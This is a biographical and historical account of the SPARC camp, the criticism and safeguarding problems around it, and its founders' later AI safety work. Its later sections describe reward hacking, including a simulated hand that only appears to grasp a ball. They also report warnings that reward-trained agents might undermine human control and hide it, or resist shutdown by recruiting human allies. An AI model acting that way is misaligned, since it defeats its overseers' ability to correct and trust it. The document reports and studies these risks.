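Yuan, who taught at the 2013 camp, seems to have seen it differently. According to a LessWrong commenter, Yuan posted a Twitter thread in about 2021 expressing sadness and frustration that CFAR offered olympiad students general lessons in reasoning when its real purpose was to manipulate them into AI safety research. The commenter was working from memory and could not find the thread again, so this account may be inaccurate or leave out important qualifications.

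One of CFAR's leaders replied in the same discussion that many of the staff had sincerely wanted to help people think better, and had often succeeded. But the leader wrote that the staff had also tried to influence participants towards work the staff thought would help the world, and had drawn participants into ways of finding meaning that made them easier to influence. The leader had not seen it that way at the time, but now thought it conflicted with teaching people to reason well. The comment was about CFAR's events in general, so it is only indirect evidence about SPARC.

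Staff at ESPR had the same problem, and Sempere wrote that they were still trying to find the line between presenting an important problem and indoctrinating "impressionable young persons". In *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, a staff member who had attended the camp in 2016 said it had been important in drawing them further into these ideas, which they valued. Other staff had resisted making the camp so directly about rationality and effective altruism, and it became quite different as a result.

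People on the EA Forum have debated whether such influence is wrong in itself. One argued that high school students are more impressionable than undergraduates, especially around adults they respect. Another replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so it is reasonable to offer them good ones carefully. A third disagreed with that reply because most teenagers never encounter such a deliberate attempt to influence them.

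Zhang's description of the teaching is compatible with the funders' hopes, because instructors can present an idea without pressure even when a funder pays for the camp expecting some students to adopt it. Open Philanthropy stated its hopes publicly, but a 16-year-old applying to a free mathematics camp would have had little reason to look for them.

### The record of high school outreach

Other critics doubted that trying to interest teenagers in effective altruism worked at all. In 2019 the organisers of several outreach projects published a joint review on the EA Forum. One group had given talks to about 35,000 people, most of them high school students, and knew of only two people whom the talks had strongly affected, both of them at university. Another project tried to set up student-led clubs. At least 82 students completed its opening survey and 21 completed its closing survey, although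 the organisers believed the true numbers were higher.

One contributor estimated that more than five years of full-time work on the projects had led three students to get involved in university groups or change their career plans, led 10 to 20 to start fundraisers or eat less meat, and raised less than $20,000. He was surprised by how little this was, but said good results from SPARC would make him more optimistic about carefully targeted programs.

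A later post on the forum defended such programs. Its author argued that the failed projects had been brief and had accepted almost anyone, and that a few hours of talks would do just as little for randomly chosen undergraduates. SPARC and ESPR selected their students and spent much longer with them. The author knew "a decent number" of alumni of the two camps who now worked on problems that effective altruists consider most important, but acknowledged that the cause was hard to establish.

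Some commenters still preferred to work with undergraduates because high school students may lose interest during college. One said that data from SPARC could change his mind, but SPARC has not published the figures that both sides wanted. The review is weak evidence against SPARC because it covered very different projects. SPARC's stated aim is to train future leaders in any field, so it could succeed without producing any effective altruists.

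### The safeguarding failure at ESPR

The best-documented harm to these camps' reputation came from ESPR. CFAR helped run it with a $340,000 grant that Open Philanthropy made in May 2017, according to Timelines Wiki. That summer CFAR let a man assist at the camp although several of its staff had found him manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. In 2018 people publicly accused him of abusing former partners, and CFAR considered the accusations credible.

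CFAR described its mistakes in a 2019 statement. During the camp, the man had invited a student who was a minor to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a member of CFAR's staff to ask the camp director for permission. By the time other staff members intervened, the student had already decided not to go. The student later said they had not been harmed, and CFAR did not believe that any other student had been. CFAR did not invite the man back to its youth programs but continued to let him attend other events, which it later considered another mistake.

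CFAR blamed itself for spending little time vetting volunteers and for lacking procedures that would still work when someone manipulated its staff. It adopted policies to make it easier for staff to raise concerns and veto invitations. Critics on the EA Forum found little evidence that these changes were adequate, and one argued that the failures should disqualify CFAR from running residential retreats. A CFAR leader replied that the organization had stopped running programs for minors once it understood what had happened.

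ESPR became a separate nonprofit in 2019. CFAR did not list SPARC among the events the man had attended, but SPARC depended on CFAR for support, and CFAR was still receiving grants on its behalf in 2022. Other organisations faced the risk too. In *Running an EA outreach project involving high school* (2021), the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism asked anyone planning a similar program to contact it, because working with high school students carries risks that are rarer with adults.

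## What the founders did next in AI safety

Christiano, Steinhardt and Critch all went on to work in AI safety, and by late 2026 Christiano and Steinhardt had roles in scrutinizing OpenAI from outside the company. The three started with different views of the problem. Steinhardt in particular disagreed with MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, while SPARC was still new.

### Steinhardt's early views on AI risk

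As a doctoral student at Stanford, Steinhardt answered questions about AI on LessWrong. He thought a human-level AI might very quickly acquire a lot of resources and power. He was more sceptical that an AI would become qualitatively more intelligent than people, but he thought a program no cleverer than a person could still be a serious threat if it could easily copy and transmit itself. He considered this one of many possible futures and did not want to base his decisions on it. The prospect of very advanced AI had influenced his choice of field, but he mostly chose research problems for their technical importance.

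In late 2013, Steinhardt discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, a researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. The transcript is in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). Steinhardt began with three disagreements. He doubted that AI researchers generally saw reflection, meaning an AI's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He was not sure that mathematicians had the best skills for the work. He also questioned whether developers had to design an AI for safety from the start, because he thought they could add safety later with enough technical research.

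Muehlhauser had hoped in 2012 that SPARC would help MIRI find young mathematicians, but by 2013 one of the camp's main organisers was questioning whether mathematicians were the right people to look for.

The longest argument was about testing. Yudkowsky said that an AI could behave well in 10,000 simulations and still fail in the real world, because the real world differs from the simulations. He expected circumstances to change much more once an AI became superintelligent, and he feared that an AI able to modify itself could do permanent damage with a single bad change. He therefore doubted that statistical testing could establish even a 90% chance of safety. Steinhardt agreed that making a superintelligence safe would take far more work than making a Mars rover reliable, but he did not want to rely entirely on formal proofs. He gave the example of the human brain, which spreads its decisions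 over many parts and keeps working when one fails.

Christiano was closer to MIRI's research at the time. Muehlhauser told the meeting that Christiano was developing a result from a MIRI workshop held in November 2012, three months after the first SPARC. The logician Alfred Tarski had proved that no consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can define truth for its own statements. Christiano and his colleagues showed that a system could instead assign probabilities to its own statements and describe those probabilities with an arbitrarily small error. They hoped this would help researchers understand how an AI could reason reliably about itself, the problem whose standing Steinhardt had questioned.

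### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Three SPARC instructors helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in June 2016 and became one of the field's best-known papers. Its six authors were Amodei, Chris Olah, Steinhardt, Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané. Steinhardt was still at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Schulman, who taught at SPARC in 2016 or 2017, worked at OpenAI.

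The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from the poor design of a machine learning system. The authors wanted problems that researchers could study in the systems of the time, without assuming anything about superintelligence. They described five, using the example of a cleaning robot:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way across the room.
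- **Reward hacking.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but its owner has no time to check every object.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should try out new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift.** The robot learned to clean offices and now has to work safely in a factory.

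The last problem is close to the one Yudkowsky raised in 2013, but in a form that researchers could test with ordinary experiments. In its biography *Jacob Steinhardt*, the AI safety nonprofit LawZero calls the paper the field's "foundational research roadmap" and says that Steinhardt wrote it. He was one of six authors, listed after Amodei and Olah.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. His main technical contribution is in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Normally a programmer has to write a formula for the reward, which is hard for many tasks, including some that people can judge at a glance, such as a backflip.

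In June 2017 Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and three colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which replaced the formula with people's judgements. Researchers had trained simpler programs on such comparisons before, but this paper made the method work with large neural networks and relatively little human effort. It has four steps, which repeat throughout training:

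1. The program acts in its environment, and a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. The person chooses the better clip or calls them equally good.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The program trains to earn as much reward as possible from the reward model, and its new behaviour supplies more clips.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If clip A has a total of R_A and clip B a total of R_B, the model's predicted probability that the person prefers A is

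P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the choices people actually made, scored by the logarithm of that probability. Apart from a constant, this is the scoring rule Critch used in his calibration game. The rule is standard in statistics, so the resemblance is not a sign that the camp influenced the paper.

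The researchers tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games without giving the program the true score. With 700 human comparisons, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true score. With 5,500 comparisons, the program learned a good deal in most Atari games but often did worse than one trained on the true score. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

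The experiments also revealed two weaknesses. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, a program playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and so kept up endless rallies. In another experiment, which OpenAI described in a blog post, a simulated hand learned to earn reward by hovering between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to grasp the ball, a simple case of reward hacking.

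OpenAI then applied the method to language models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Its first author was Nisan Stiennon, who had run the Berkeley seminar with Critch and taught at the early camps, and its last author was Christiano. They trained a model on people's choices between summaries, and readers preferred its summaries to those of a model ten times larger that had only imitated human ones. But when they trained a model too hard against the reward model, which predicted people's preferences, the predicted score kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

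In 2022 OpenAI used the same approach to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used nearly the same training. The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard part of making chatbots.

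Some people in AI safety think RLHF did harm by making language models easier to sell, which attracted investment in more powerful ones. Christiano defended the work in a 2023 essay. He argued that researchers needed a basic method before they could make progress on harder alignment problems, and that companies would soon have found other ways to make the models useful. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without RLHF.

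### Christiano after OpenAI

In 2021 Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. ARC also started a team to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and that team became the independent evaluator METR. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, he became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. The US government had set up the institute within NIST, its standards agency, and it is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On his website, Christiano says he is ARC's executive director and CAISI's former technical lead and current adviser.

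Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026 because he thought the AI safety community undervalued its approach. ARC wants to explain step by step how a neural network's calculations produce its behaviour, use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and train it differently if the predicted behaviour is bad. The plan assumes that good explanations exist for everything a computer program does, which Christiano considers very likely. It also assumes that finding an explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of that below 50%. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

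In September 2026, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety throughout OpenAI. He is a non-voting observer on the company's own board. At CAISI, he agreed to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI might soon automate AI research, which could then speed up enormously. The second was that companies were training AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which might lead the agents to undermine human control and hide what they had done. This second problem is a more dangerous version of the one with the simulated hand.

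Christiano estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years, and stressed that these figures were subjective. He sounded more worried in *Paul Christiano*, a November interview with Patel (2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers did not slow down. That month he also gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reported his warning that an AI resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether the AI, a company or the government was to blame.

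Christiano's appointment divided readers of LessWrong, where he posted the same statement as *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. One critic argued that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and the critic, to act with less integrity, and that Christiano would now be less able to speak honestly about AI companies. Others asked why he had never publicly disclosed the non-disparagement agreement he signed when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, and said that he owned no OpenAI equity and had owned none when he joined the government. One of those who had raised the issue found his explanation reasonable and the new role defensible.

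One reader had seen a claim that the committee could delay releases and asked for more information. The reader added that most of the danger comes from training models and running them inside the company before release. Another reader then quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general that lets the committee stop a model's release.

### Steinhardt at Berkeley and Transluce

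Steinhardt's doctoral research was on machine learning that still works when some of the data is unreliable or malicious. His thesis was titled "Learning from Untrusted Data", according to Hertz Foundation's *Jacob Steinhardt, PhD*. This fits the position he took in 2013, when he looked to robustness and statistics as well as proof. According to SCAI's *Jacob Steinhardt*, he was later a research scientist at OpenAI and is now an associate professor at Berkeley. He also helped create MMLU, which tests language models with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, though his student Dan Hendrycks was the first author.

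The Hertz Foundation also lists him as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, SPARC's largest known funder. It does not say when he began, so he may not have been an adviser when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the camp in 2016.

In October 2024 Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that he leads. *Introducing Transluce* set out the lab's plan to build open tools for understanding AI systems and steering them in the public interest. A reader described using one of these tools on Llama, Meta's language model, which had answered that "berry" contains no letter r. The tool showed activity in neurons, the network's small processing units, associated with Indian cities and currency, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

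Transluce will help check OpenAI's safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names it as one of four outside organisations whose staff will work inside the company, along with METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week trial due to begin in early December. Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will have access to several models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and to the raw chains of thought, which are the text the models produce while working through a problem.

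OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released, but it can tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions. It accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and that many safety researchers thought the program fell far short. Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

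Transluce, Steinhardt's organisation, will send its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can appeal to it in a dispute with OpenAI. The committee includes Christiano, with whom Steinhardt organised SPARC and wrote *Concrete Problems*. Their long acquaintance may help the committee understand the findings, but it also makes these two checks on OpenAI less independent of each other than they appear.

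### Critch from MIRI to Berkeley

Critch completed a doctorate in algebraic geometry at Berkeley in 2013 and worked on CFAR's curriculum until 2014. He spent about a year trading stocks with algorithms, then was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. There he studied how programs might cooperate if they could read each other's code. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Critch considered programs that cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed amount of computation, that the other program will cooperate with them. He proved that with enough computation such programs do cooperate, even though each one's choice seems to depend on the other's.

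Andrew Critch worked full-time at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021, according to the Foresight Institute's page on him. He also founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that gives practical help to research groups. In 2020 he and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, which assesses 29 areas of AI research by how much they could reduce the risk of human extinction.

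The agenda introduces the idea of "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that would transform the world at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop once it was in use. An AI could be prepotent without being more intelligent than people in every way. Critch and Krueger also sort problems by the number of people and AI systems involved. Much alignment research is about how to get one AI to do what one person wants. They argue that this will not be enough, because many companies and governments will use many AI systems that affect one another, and a disaster could result even if each system did what its owner wanted. To reduce that risk, they recommend more research on how groups of people can understand, instruct and control groups of AI systems.

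In spring 2022 Critch became chief executive of Encultured AI, a company he co-founded that now does business as HealthcareAgents. The Foresight Institute says he still works about one day a week at the Berkeley center.

### Yuan, Salamon and Zhang

Much less is known about Yuan's later work. On his undated LessWrong profile, Qiaochu_Yuan, he describes himself as an occasional volunteer instructor and mentor at CFAR, and says he is on trial for a job at MIRI as a "machine learning living library". The title suggests that he would keep MIRI's researchers informed about machine learning, but there is no public sign that the trial led to a permanent job. In a comment on the same page, he recalled that the people behind Arbital, a website for mathematical explanations, asked him to write for it in 2016. He made only a few small edits because he preferred answering questions from particular people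 on a mathematics forum.

Salamon was still CFAR's executive director in May 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality* (2016). Zhang, then a visiting assistant professor at Berkeley, stayed in mathematics and still directs SPARC.

### Whether the camp explains these careers

The founders were interested in AI before they started SPARC, so their later careers don't show that SPARC leads people into AI safety. Christiano wrote on LessWrong in December 2010 about using encryption to contain a dangerous AI, and he was a research associate at the Singularity Institute before the first camp. Salamon had worked there since 2008. Steinhardt said that long-term concerns about AI had influenced his choice of field, and Critch had already helped found CFAR, which grew out of the institute.

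A more likely explanation is that the camp and the careers had shared causes. Someone with great mathematical ability, an interest in large-scale problems and friends around MIRI would be more likely than most people both to teach at SPARC and to work in AI safety, even if teaching at the camp had no effect on anyone's career. Schulman, for example, probably began working on *Concrete Problems* before he taught at the camp. The paper came out in June 2016, and the earliest known record of his teaching at SPARC is from 2016 or 2017.

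SPARC may have strengthened some of these relationships. It gave Christiano and Steinhardt a joint project four years before they wrote *Concrete Problems* together. But both had studied at MIT, and Steinhardt had met Amodei through other work by 2013, so they could easily have written the paper without the camp.

The teachers' careers show only that the students met people who cared a great deal about AI safety. The students arrived as teenagers, and most did not choose the camp for its links to the subject. There is clearer evidence that the founders' work influenced the camp. In a 2015 proposal to the Future of Life Institute, which Open Philanthropy quotes, Steinhardt promised many classes on AI and related technical subjects, including two on AI's effects on society, and such sessions seem to have followed in 2016.
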